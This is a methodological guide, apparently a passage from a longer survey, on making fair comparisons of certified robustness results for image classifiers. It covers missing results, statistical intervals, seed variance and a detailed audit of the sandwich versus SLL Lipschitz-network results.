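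A comparison of two methods' average results should include only datasets on which both have results at the same radii. Even then, separate results for each dataset are more useful, because an average over a ten-class and a hundred-class problem has no clear meaning.

### What to do about an empty cell

A comparison table should at least mark a missing result "not reported" and use zero only for a measured value of zero. A dash is ambiguous, since it means "out of memory" in one table by Lai and colleagues but only that a competitor's result is missing in the ImageNet table of Hu and colleagues. If the reason is known, the cell should include it, because readers can check a reason like "out of memory on a 32-gigabyte processor".

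Sometimes another group has already run the method. For example, Lai and colleagues trained SOC networks on Tiny ImageNet, and the widest network reached 27.3% certified accuracy. They used their own loss function, so the result is for SOC layers with a newer training recipe, not the method as originally published. The table cell should include the number, the group that produced it and the change to the recipe.

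Running the baseline on the new dataset is the most convincing way to fill in a missing result. For smoothing, certifying every method on the same 500 CIFAR-100 images would take only about two hours per network at the speed of Cohen and colleagues. Using a subset doesn't shorten training, though, and it is pointless for Lipschitz networks, which can certify the full test set with very little compute. Tuning is the larger problem, because whoever runs the baseline must search for settings that its inventors never published for the new dataset.

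**Re-certifying a released model** takes less compute than training a new one, but it rarely provides a result for a missing dataset, because a network trained on CIFAR-10 has ten outputs and can't classify CIFAR-100 images. It works if the authors released a network for the missing dataset without publishing its result. It also works in part for diffusion-denoised smoothing, where an existing CIFAR-100 classifier can be combined with an existing diffusion model and certified without any training. Whoever writes the comparison should label that result as their own new run of the method.

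Re-certification is better suited to filling gaps in the radii. Some missing values can be bounded without running the model, because certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows. BRONet has no published ImageNet result at radius 1.0, but with generated data it certifies 21.6% at 108/255. The same network can therefore certify at most 21.6% at 1.0, which is below LipNeXt's 22.4%, and the table can list the result as "at most 21.6%". This doesn't show that the BRONet design is worse at 1.0, since Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for that radius and nobody has done the same for BRONet.

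Asking the authors takes one email and can produce unpublished results, weights or an explanation of why a result is missing. This is how the CROWN-IBP team learned about the extra adversarial training in the IBP baseline. However, authors may remember a run but not its settings, and they may be more willing to send good results than bad ones. A number obtained by email needs the date, the settings and preferably the model, so that someone can check it.

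A writer can always restrict the claim to shared datasets without extra work. The published table can support "higher certified accuracy than AOL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255", but not "higher certified accuracy than AOL" alone, which could lead readers to assume that the ranking holds elsewhere.

Rankings change between datasets. At 36/255, AOL leads a 20-layer SOC network on CIFAR-10 by 64.0% to 62.6% but trails it on CIFAR-100 by 33.7% to 34.8%. Hu and colleagues quote figures that put the Sandwich method 1.4 points behind SLL on CIFAR-100 but 1.5 points ahead on Tiny ImageNet. If two methods have only CIFAR-10 results in common, their order there is weak evidence of their order on other datasets.

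### Why Tiny ImageNet cannot fill an ImageNet cell

Tiny ImageNet has only a fifth of ImageNet's classes, smaller images and a much smaller training set, so it is a poor substitute. It is still the most tempting one because it takes its name and images from ImageNet.

The number of classes alone can change the result considerably. To save computation, Hu and colleagues tested different shapes of LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at a radius of 1.0. One configuration with a billion parameters had 51.7% clean and 30.0% certified accuracy on those classes, but 40.2% and 21.1% on all 1,000. Entering the 400-class result in an ImageNet column would overstate certified accuracy by 8.9 points, and a 200-class result would probably overstate it by more.

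The same ℓ2 radius allows only a fainter perturbation on a larger image. If a 64×64 image with a faint adversarial pattern is enlarged to 224×224, the pattern looks the same but covers 3.5 × 3.5 times as many pixels, so its ℓ2 norm is 3.5 times as large. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on a 224×224 ImageNet image therefore corresponds to only about 10/255 on the 64×64 image. The pattern's ℓ∞ norm doesn't change.

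This may be one reason why the results of the two families move in opposite directions. LipNeXt certifies 35.0% on Tiny ImageNet and 41.2% on ImageNet, although ImageNet has five times as many classes. Its ImageNet model is also eight times larger and was trained on far more images. LiResNet and BRONet do better on ImageNet too. The best IBP result in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* falls from 26.4% on Tiny ImageNet to 13.3% on ImageNet at the same image size and ℓ∞ radius. An ImageNet result can therefore be higher or lower than the Tiny ImageNet result, and no single correction factor would fit both families.

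Each reduced version of ImageNet needs its own column, labelled with the number of classes and the image size. For a subset of classes, the label should also identify which ones, because 200 randomly chosen classes may be easier to tell apart than 200 classes of dog breeds and similar animals.

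## Deciding whether a difference is real

Even under matched conditions, one method can score higher than another by luck. The scores depend partly on which test images were used, on the random seed, which fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training images, and, in randomized smoothing, on the noise drawn for the votes. These effects differ greatly in size, so it helps to estimate each one separately.

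### The test images

If a method certifies a share p of n randomly chosen images, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the method's certified accuracy on the whole population the images were drawn from. When two methods are tested on separate samples, the variances add, so the interval for the gap between them is about √2 times as wide as the interval for either method if their standard errors are similar.

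| Images certified | Interval at 40% certified accuracy | Gap needed between two methods on separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 13.6 points |
| 500 | ±4.3 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 | 0.6 |

Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so their certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.4 points. A competitor who reports 53% on another 500 images hasn't shown an improvement.

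The confidence interval matters when the claim is that one method is better, because that claim extends to new images. It isn't needed to report that one network leads another by 13 images on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

### What per-image results add

Two methods tested on the same images share most of their luck, since an easy sample helps both. Only the images that one method certifies and the other doesn't carry information about the difference. Suppose A and B both run on the same 500 images, and 25 are certified only by A and 15 only by B. A leads by 10 images, or 2 points. With b = 25 and c = 15, the standard error of the lead is

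√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 0.2) / 500 ≈ 1.26 points,

which gives an interval of about ±2.5 points. The separate-sample formula would have given about ±6. A's lead is still uncertain, because the interval runs from −0.5 to 4.5.

McNemar's test also works for small counts. If the methods were equally good, each of the 40 images would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. Forty tosses split 25 to 15 or more unevenly about 15% of the time.

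The same test helps with the ImageNet result of Hedayatnia and colleagues, whose new training method certified 74 of 100 images against 68 for ordinary fine-tuning. If both versions ran on the same 100 images and the new one gained six without losing any, a split this one-sided would occur by chance only 3% of the time. If it gained seven and lost one, which would give the same totals, the probability would be 7%.

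Quoted baselines rarely allow a paired comparison because papers print only totals, which determine b − c but not b + c. If A certifies 200 of 500 images and B certifies 190, they may disagree on as few as 10 images or as many as 390, so the interval for the 2-point gap could be anywhere from ±1.2 to ±7.7 points. The separate-sample formula is a conservative substitute as long as both methods tend to succeed on the same images. A paired comparison requires per-image results, or the released models and the time to certify them again.

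Mao and colleagues published counts that show how much the separate-sample formula overstates the uncertainty for certified training. For each test image, they counted how many of their six networks, one per training method, certified it. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, all six certified 4,311 images and none certified 2,350. Independent successes would have put only 507 and 35 images in those groups. An image certified by k of the six networks separates k(6 − k) of the 15 possible pairs, so the counts also give the average disagreement between two networks:

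| Benchmark | Average disagreement | Interval for a gap, same 10,000 images | Interval from totals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.6% of images | ±0.25 points | ±0.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 15.1% | ±0.76 | ±1.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 11.2% | ±0.66 | ±1.3 |

MTL-IBP leads IBP by at most 0.47 points at 8/255, which is smaller than the paired interval. TAPS's 0.15-point lead over IBP on MNIST in CTBench is also smaller than the paired interval.

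Readers can also use per-image counts to answer questions that totals leave open. Mao and colleagues ran two complete verifiers, MN-BaB and Oval, on CIFAR-10. The two disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255, so swapping one for the other would change certified accuracy by at most 0.15 percentage points.

### Fresh noise in randomized smoothing

Certifying a smoothed classifier twice gives slightly different radii because the program draws new noisy copies of each image each time. At the usual sample size of 100,000 copies, the effect on certified accuracy is tiny. For example, the certified accuracy of Sun and colleagues' Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5 falls by 11 points between radii of 0 and 0.25, or roughly 4 images of 10,000 for every 0.001 of radius. Fresh noise typically moves a radius near 0.25 by about 0.002, so only about twenty images are close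 enough to the threshold to change status. Some gain certification and others lose it, and the total varies with a standard deviation of about 2 images, or 0.02 points. With 1,000 copies, the standard deviation would be about 7 images.

Methods that choose σ separately for each image can be less stable. One such method, by Alfarra and colleagues, searches for the best σ using a single noisy copy of the image per step. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes the outcome as highly random. It also argues that the resulting radii are invalid, because the formula of Cohen and colleagues assumes the same σ at every nearby image. Alfarra and colleagues later added a fix that reserves a region around each image already processed. Results can then depend on the order of the test images, so a fair comparison would have to use the worst order.

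### A study of training seeds

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports the most alarming figures on training seeds. Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. The networks in each group had the same architecture and training settings but different seeds. They then ran the αβ-CROWN verifier on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. They also split these images in half and checked whether the seeds that did well on one half did well on the other.

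| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Mean certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.46 |
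| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

Le and Cao compare these standard deviations with the gains in 11 papers on certified robustness that reported no confidence intervals. Each paper's largest gain in any experiment was between 2.04 and 9.85 points. All 11 gains are below the highest standard deviation on either dataset, and they conclude that such results are "likely unconvincing".

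The conclusion would follow if the networks in those papers varied as much as these did, but there are reasons to doubt that. Le and Cao used ordinary training, not certified training or a Lipschitz design. Ordinary training doesn't aim to make networks verifiable, so it isn't surprising that these networks vary in verifiability. Some of the variation may also come from the verifier running out of time, since the results don't separate images with an adversarial example from those the verifier left undecided.

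The largest spread also occurs where certified accuracy falls most steeply. On MNIST, the mean drops by 59 points between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, so a network that tolerates perturbations 0.001 larger than average would have a certified accuracy about 30 points higher at 0.007. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a variation of about 14% in the radius the networks tolerate. The usual MNIST benchmarks use radii of 0.1 and 0.3, which are 14 and 43 times as large as 0.007, and networks with certified training are still certified on more than 90% of images at those radii.

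The networks probably differ in training time as well as seed, because Le and Cao stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. This stopping rule also keeps clean accuracy almost constant by design, which partly explains why the spread in certified accuracy on MNIST is up to 500 times the spread in clean accuracy.

For the Mars images, the statistical evidence comes from a single radius. Le and Cao tested whether the true standard deviation exceeds 8.5 points, the second-largest gain in their survey, and found that it does (p = 0.046). They used the standard deviation at radius 0.0009, which was 11.8, the highest among the six radii. At the other five, the standard deviation is between 4.9 and 6.3, below the 8.5 threshold.

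Le and Cao read the weak correlations between halves as a sign that a lucky seed may lose its advantage on new images. The small number of images could explain much of the weakness. With 50 images in each half, a network's score has a standard error of up to 7 points, which can hide real differences between seeds. Ten seeds are also too few to measure a correlation precisely, and the 95% interval for the estimate of 0.31 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

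The study's advice to report uncertainty is still right, and its results are a warning for methods whose certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. LipNeXt, a method from one of the 11 papers, loses about 0.4 points per brightness step on CIFAR-10 between radii of 36/255 and 108/255. If its radii varied by 14% between seeds, its result at 36/255 would move by about 2 points, close to its 2.6-point lead over BRONet. A few repeated runs could show whether they vary that much.

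### Repeated runs with certified training

For IBP-based methods, repeated runs do exist, and they show far smaller variation. Mao and colleagues trained every method in CTBench with three seeds and give the mean and standard deviation of certified accuracy:

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.25 ± 0.03 | 93.82 ± 0.10 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 34.99 ± 0.28 | 19.87 ± 0.19 |
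| CROWN-IBP | 98.17 ± 0.05 | 93.84 ± 0.12 | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 32.49 ± 0.18 | 21.69 ± 0.42 |
| SABR | 98.42 ± 0.03 | 93.64 ± 0.06 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 34.97 ± 0.62 | 21.14 ± 0.20 |
| TAPS | 98.50 ± 0.04 | 93.90 ± 0.11 | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 34.89 ± 0.40 | 21.54 ± 0.22 |
| STAPS | 98.38 ± 0.10 | 93.60 ± 0.05 | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 35.32 ± 0.25 | 22.03 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.31 ± 0.06 | 93.82 ± 0.21 | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.23 ± 0.18 | 27.49 ± 0.21 |

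The largest standard deviation across seeds in CTBench is 0.68 points. Le and Cao's survey lists gains of 9.85 points for CROWN-IBP and 7.26 for SABR, and neither method's standard deviation in CTBench exceeds 0.62. Variation between seeds can't account for gains that large, though unequal tuning might. CTBench doesn't include smoothing or Lipschitz methods, so its results can't be used to judge whether seed variation explains the survey's gains for those methods.

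A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very rough. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, so the 0.09 for TAPS doesn't mean TAPS is unusually stable. Pooling the six methods gives steadier estimates of about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 at either radius, 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.1 on MNIST at radius 0.3.

MTL-IBP leads IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by an average of 8.68 points, with an interval of about ±1.2 for the choice of seeds, so the difference is real. Its 0.04-point average lead over STAPS is negligible. At 8/255, every method except CROWN-IBP averages between 34.89% and 35.32%. STAPS ranks fifth of six in CTBench's main results at that radius but first by average, so the main ranking there is mostly noise.

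Mao and colleagues say that most of their improvements over the literature exceed three standard deviations. For certified accuracy, 15 of the 30 improvements do, and none of those 15 is at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

Small networks can vary more. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports ten seeds of IBP training at a radius of 0.3. On MNIST, the standard deviation was 0.56 points for a small convolutional network and 2.45 points for a fully connected one, whose results ranged from 65% to 74%. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the standard deviations were 0.86 and 1.82 points, respectively. So a figure of 0.4 points needs to be checked before it is applied to another architecture.

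### How many seeds and images a gain needs

The next table shows what is needed for the 95% interval around an observed gain to exclude zero. The image columns leave out the variation between seeds, and the seed columns leave out the variation from the choice of images.

| Observed gain | Images, separate samples | Images, same sample | Seeds per method, standard deviation 0.4 | Seeds, 2.45 | Seeds, 11.8 |
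|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18,400 | 5,800 | 3 | 48 | about 1,070 |
| 3 points | 2,050 | 640 | 2 | 7 | about 120 |
| 5 points | 740 | 230 | 2 | 4 | 45 |

The image counts are based on a certified accuracy of about 40% when methods are tested on separate samples, and on 15% disagreement between methods when they are tested on the same images. These counts are minimums, because a method whose true gain is exactly 1 point will show a smaller gain in half of all experiments. Detecting that gain four times out of five takes about twice as many images.

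Both kinds of chance affect a real comparison, so it needs a little more than either column suggests. For networks that vary like those in CTBench, a 1-point gain on CIFAR-10 needs the full test set and about five seeds per method. Three seeds per method are enough for a 3-point gain if both methods are tested on the same 1,000 images, or for a 5-point gain if they are tested on the same 500. If each method is tested on a separate sample of 500 images, even a 5-point gain is inconclusive, regardless of the number of seeds.

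A baseline quoted from another paper is usually a single number, without per-image results. Averaging five runs of the new method doesn't reduce the seed variation in the baseline's single run, and without per-image results the comparison has to use the wider, unpaired interval. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, with a seed standard deviation of 0.4 points, the new method's average then has to lead by about 1.6 points for the difference to count as real.

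### The best of many runs

These calculations assume that nobody picked the runs for their results. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of a hundred 2.5. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points, an author who compares the best of ten runs with a single run of an equally good baseline will report an average gain of about 0.6 points. Reporting the best of ten runs for both methods removes this bias only if their results vary equally, because the best run of a more variable method is, on average, further above its mean.

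Tuning with a single seed can favor that seed, even if nobody reruns a finished configuration. The MNIST results in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* turned out to be the best of all ten seeds, at 74.0% against a mean of 70.7% for the fully connected network and 86.8% against 86.1% for the convolutional one. The paper explains that this was to be expected because the tuning had used that seed. The FashionMNIST runs reused the MNIST settings without further tuning, and the same seed was below average for one network (40.4% against 41.5%) and above average for the other (52.0% against 51.3%).

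CTBench shows a milder form of the same effect. Its main results are above the three-run averages in 23 of 30 cases, by about 0.2 points on average for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

Le and Cao defend averaging across seeds against the objection that a certificate belongs to one network, so a developer could train ten and deploy the best. They reply that this makes the seed another hyperparameter tuned on the test images. If the developer uses separate validation images to choose the network, the test result describes that network fairly, but a claim about the training method still needs the average. The cleanest way to get that average is to fix the configuration, then retrain it with seeds that weren't used in tuning.

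## Writing the comparison and auditing a published one

After tracing, matching and testing the numbers, the writer still has to put them in a table and describe what they show. Two papers on Lipschitz networks provide a good test case. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens et al., 2023) introduced the SLL layer. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) introduced the sandwich layer and compared it with SLL results quoted from the first paper.

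### Laying out the table

It makes sense to group rows by threat model and then by certificate type, because results from different groups have no common ranking. Brau and colleagues mark the difference between certificates in an overview of defences. Formal verification and Lipschitz networks get a tick for certification, and randomized smoothing gets a tick in brackets because its guarantee is probabilistic. A finished table could look like this:

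| Method | Tiny ImageNet, clean / certified | ImageNet, clean / certified | Source | Outside data | Parameters | Certification | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ℓ2, 36/255, deterministic** | | | | | | | |
| SLL X-Large | 32.1% / 23.2%, from faulty code | not reported | quoted from its inventors | none | 1.1 billion | Lipschitz bound | mean of 3 |
| Sandwich | 33.4% / 24.7% | not reported | quoted from its inventors | none | 39 million | Lipschitz bound | mean of 3 |
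| **ℓ2, 0.5, probabilistic** | | | | | | | |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing | not reported | 82.8% / 71.1% | quoted from its inventors | yes, for the classifier | 857 million | 10,000 noisy copies | not applicable |

"Not reported" means the writer searched for a result and found none. "Not applicable" means the quantity has no meaning for that row, such as the number of training runs for a system built entirely from existing models. "Failed to run" means someone tried the experiment and could not finish it, as with the wide LOT networks that ran out of memory. The writer should give the reason for a failed run, since only this mark can count against a method.

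The source column should show whether a number is quoted, re-certified or re-run. Meunier and colleagues state which baselines they reproduced and which one they only quoted because its code was not yet public. A column for tuning effort is also useful, although many entries will be "not reported". According to Kaulen and colleagues, most papers on certified training disclose neither what they tuned for nor how. Everything else can go into the record for each number.

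### Three grades of claim

The strongest claim, "method A is better than method B under these conditions", needs a controlled comparison, in which the same people train both methods with the same components and equal tuning effort, certify them in the same way and repeat the runs. If some conditions match but one that could explain the gap differs, the comparison is partly matched and supports only "this system scores higher". A table of quoted numbers supports "the highest figure we found", with the date of the search.

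The grade applies to a pair of rows, so one table can contain all three grades. Hedayatnia and colleagues claim "new state-of-the-art performance" on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The claim is wrong for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, because Carlini and colleagues had already published a higher result with a larger classifier. The paper's controlled experiment supports a narrower claim, that its training method beats ordinary fine-tuning when both use the same components.

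*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) is more careful. It compares the gains from its ℓ∞ training method with those in earlier papers, measured against both results in the literature and baselines that each paper had re-tuned. It notes that the earlier gains come from single seeds and that its own method needs extra computation. It excludes CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from this comparison because Lipschitz-based methods lead there.

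### The sandwich and SLL table

An SLL layer computes x − 2WT⁻¹ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where W holds the weights and T is a diagonal matrix large enough to keep the layer 1-Lipschitz. A sandwich layer puts a ReLU between two weight matrices and constrains the matrices jointly, which allows larger weights than constraining each one separately. In one sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 1, the product of the weight matrices' norms was about 66.

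Wang and Manchester first tested the layers by fitting a square wave with networks of about 130,000 parameters each. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the steepest slope they found was 94.0% of the bound for the sandwich network and 67.9% for SLL. With a bound of 1, both networks reached 99.9%. The certified comparison also used a bound of 1, so the square-wave fit gives no reason to expect the sandwich network to have an advantage there.

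Their certified results are below. Where an SLL number differs from the one in the SLL paper, the original is in brackets.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| SLL Small | 41 million | 44.9% | 34.7% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| SLL X-Large | 236 million | 46.5% | 36.5% | 28.4% (29.0%) | 22.7% (23.3%) |
| Sandwich | 26 million | 46.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
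| **Tiny ImageNet** | | | | | |
| SLL Small | 167 million | 26.6% | 19.5% | 12.2% (14.2%) | 10.4% |
| SLL X-Large | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.0% (23.2%) | 16.9% (16.8%) | 12.3% (12.0%) |
| Sandwich | 39 million | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |

Six of the 16 SLL values differ from the source. Five of them match the values for SLL Large, one row higher in the original table, so the most likely cause is a copying error, though they could also come from an earlier version of the SLL paper. The sixth, 12.2%, looks like a typing error, and it inflates the sandwich network's lead over SLL Small at 72/255 from 3.9 points to 5.9. None of the six differences changes which network ranks higher.

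### What lies behind 24.7% against 19.5%

Wang and Manchester call their advantage over SLL Small on Tiny ImageNet substantial, giving the example of 24.7% versus 19.5% at 36/255. Both numbers are copied correctly. The next step is to compare how the two networks were trained.

| Condition | SLL Small | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 20 convolutional and 7 dense, all residual | 8 convolutional and 3 dense |
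| Epochs | 1,000 | not stated; 100 in the paper's CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet attack tests |
| Loss | cross-entropy, temperature 0.25, offset 3√2/2 | the same |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.01, triangular schedule | the same |
| Augmentation | no details in the paper | the same as SLL, according to Wang and Manchester |
| Input normalization | not mentioned | none |
| Last-layer normalization | stated for CIFAR-100 only | yes |
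| Training runs | mean of 3 | mean of 3 |

The training schedule can't explain the sandwich network's lead. If the sandwich network trained for 100 epochs, SLL trained for 1,000, and training the sandwich network for longer would probably have widened its lead. SLL also has the advantage in model size, with more than four times as many parameters.

Input normalization rescales pixel values before they enter the network, which also magnifies any perturbation. Wang and Manchester report a magnification of about 4.1 times on the CIFAR-10 networks, which would cut every certified radius to about a quarter. They removed normalization for the certified comparison. The SLL paper doesn't mention normalization, so SLL was probably also certified without it.

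Last-layer normalization is the most serious difference. A 1-Lipschitz network normally has to limit the norm of its whole final weight matrix, which becomes more restrictive as the number of classes grows. Last-layer normalization instead scales each class's weights to length 1, and the certificate accounts for the distance between two classes' weights. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) introduced the technique and reports that it raised a small SOC network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 36/255 from 27.86% to 31.93%.

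If SLL Small was trained without the technique on Tiny ImageNet and would have gained as much from it, it would have reached 23.6%, and the sandwich network's lead would shrink from 5.2 points to 1.1. With the same gain, SLL X-Large would be ahead of the sandwich network. This estimate is rough because the gain could differ on another dataset and architecture. Araujo and colleagues may also have used the technique on Tiny ImageNet without saying so.

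Another experiment by Wang and Manchester suggests that normalization is not the whole explanation. They trained both kinds of network themselves for 100 epochs, without last-layer normalization, and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. On Tiny ImageNet at 36/255, the small sandwich network kept 29.3% accuracy with 10 million parameters, and SLL Small kept 23.5% with 165 million. The training was closely matched, but the 5.8-point lead is in adversarial accuracy, not certified accuracy. The layer itself may not be the cause, because the architectures also differ.

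### An error in the SLL code

In October 2023, after Wang and Manchester's paper appeared, Araujo and colleagues published an erratum. Kai Hu, who later led the work on LipNeXt, had told them that their code didn't produce 1-Lipschitz layers. The formula for T divides by learned parameters q, and the code added 10⁻⁶ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

In a layer with one neuron and a weight of 1, the correct formula gives x − 2ReLU(x), whose slope is 1 or −1. The code computed x − 2(1 + 10⁻⁶/q)ReLU(x), whose slope for positive x is −(1 + 2 × 10⁻⁶/q). The difference hardly matters if q is close to 1. If q is 0.001, the layer can stretch a perturbation by 0.2%, and 135 such layers, the number in SLL X-Large, could stretch it by 31%. The reported radii would then be up to 31% too large.

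The erratum gives corrected results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are the values for SLL X-Large with a new formula for scaling q:

| Dataset | Version | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original | 65.8% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | corrected | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | original | 36.5% | 29.0% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | corrected | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |

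On CIFAR-10, the correction puts AOL ahead of SLL at 72/255 (56.4%) and 108/255 (49.0%), reversing two of the original paper's rankings. The miscopied 28.4% and 22.7% in Wang and Manchester's table happen to be closer to the corrected CIFAR-100 results than correctly copied figures would have been.

Nobody has published corrected results for Tiny ImageNet, so the 19.5% and 23.2% are not valid certified accuracies. The correction probably wouldn't close a gap of 5.2 points, since it changed the CIFAR-100 results at 36/255 by at most 0.3 points.

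### Which claims hold

The audit supports these conclusions:

- **The sandwich network scores higher than SLL Small on Tiny ImageNet.** It leads by 5.2 points at 36/255 with less than a quarter of the parameters. The comparison is partly matched, and the SLL figure still needs correcting.
- **It also has higher reported figures than SLL X-Large on Tiny ImageNet** at all three radii. The lead at 36/255 is 1.5 points, just outside the interval of about ±1.2 points for separate samples of 10,000 images. Neither table gives the spread between runs, and last-layer normalization alone could account for a lead of this size.
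- **SLL X-Large is better on CIFAR-100.** It leads by 1.4 points at 36/255 after the correction. The sandwich network is about level with SLL Small.
- **The table doesn't show that the sandwich layer is better than the SLL layer.** Wang and Manchester's abstract says that sandwich layers outperform previous approaches on certified accuracy, which is too broad even for their own results.

The table supports no claim about ImageNet, where neither paper reports a result.

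Wang and Manchester did a lot right. They say in the caption that the SLL results are quoted and that their own are averages of three runs. They print the parameter counts, so readers can see that the networks differ in size by a factor of up to 28. They include the largest SLL networks and state that these outperform their own on CIFAR-100. They also used the SLL paper's loss and augmentation, and published their code.

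The most useful missing row is SLL Small on Tiny ImageNet with last-layer normalization. In the paper's attack experiment, SLL Small took 203 seconds per epoch, so three runs of 100 epochs would have taken about 17 hours on one GPU.

The SLL paper's own comparison has a similar weakness. Its networks were trained for 1,000 epochs, while the published CPL results it compares them with come from networks that Meunier and colleagues trained for 200.

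### What later papers report

*Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) copies the Tiny ImageNet results for SLL X-Large correctly and claims higher certified accuracy than both SLL and the sandwich network. It appeared before the erratum, so its SLL results come from the faulty code.

In their 2026 comparison, Hu and colleagues use the corrected SLL results on CIFAR-100 but the uncorrected ones on Tiny ImageNet, presumably because no corrected ones exist for that dataset. They list the sandwich network with its original 24.7%, far below the 35.0% of their own LipNeXt. They also list LiResNet with 26.2%, but the coverage table built from the original papers has 30.6%. Someone would have to find the source of that difference before using either number.

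*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) provides the best later evidence on the layers themselves. It ranks six methods on what appear to be 121 test problems, judging by the degrees of freedom of its statistical test. At every certified radius, the sandwich method's average rank is about 2 and SLL's is about 3.4, a statistically significant difference. This supports a general advantage for the sandwich method, but it can't replace the missing control on Tiny ImageNet.

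### Would re-running shut out small groups?

Requiring authors to re-run every baseline would exclude many researchers. Wang and Manchester took 363 seconds per epoch to train an SLL network with 314 million parameters. If training time is proportional to network size, one run of SLL X-Large for 1,000 epochs would take about two weeks on the same processor, assuming the network fits into its memory. If reviewers required three such runs, the papers they received would mostly come from large laboratories.

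Only the strongest grade of claim requires re-running methods, and then only the methods it names. A small group can publish a useful partly matched comparison if the wording reflects what was matched. It can also choose the one control that would best test the result, such as the 17-hour SLL Small run.

Released models reduce the computation much further for Lipschitz networks. Araujo and colleagues certified the full Tiny ImageNet validation set with SLL X-Large in 8 seconds on four GPUs. Released weights could also have let anyone correct the Tiny ImageNet results without retraining. According to the erratum, values learned with the faulty formula can be put into the correct one for certification.

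A log with one line per test image is even easier to share. For 10,000 images, the image number, predicted class and certified radius fit into a file of a few hundred kilobytes. Other researchers can use it to compute certified accuracy at any radius and run a paired test against their own method. Readers can't detect a faulty certificate from the log, however, so it should accompany the weights, not replace them.

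### A procedure for authors

Conference checklists already cover much of the information a comparison needs about a new method. The checklist in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) covers code, data splits, hyperparameters and how the researchers chose them, and according to the answers, the paper reports all runs. A comparison needs the same information about the baselines.

1. Write down the claim you hope to make, with its dataset, norm and radius, and decide which grade of evidence it needs.
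2. List the competing methods and the results that exist for each. Include the strongest published one even if it uses a larger model or more data.
3. Find every quoted number in its original table. Check the row, the column and the latest version of the paper, and search for errata.
4. List the differences in training, tuning, data, model size, normalization and certification. For each one, note which method it favours.
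5. Take the largest difference that favours your own method and run the control that removes it. If you can't, lower the grade of the claim.
6. Certify all available models with the same program and settings.
7. Fix the configurations, then repeat the runs with new seeds and calculate intervals.
8. Fill in the table, with a mark and a reason for each missing result.
9. Ask someone who didn't make the table to compare each quoted value with its source.
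10. Publish the weights, the per-image logs and the number of configurations tried for each method.
11. Rewrite the claim in the abstract so that it goes no further than the evidence.

### Five questions for a reviewer

1. Who produced each number, and does it match the latest version of its source?
2. Do the compared rows have the same dataset, norm, radius and type of certificate, and did the certification settings match?
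3. Which remaining difference most favours the new method, and could it explain the gap?
4. How many configurations did the authors try for their own method and for the strongest baseline, and on which images did they choose between them?
5. Is the gap larger than the variation between test images and training runs, and does the abstract claim only what that gap supports?
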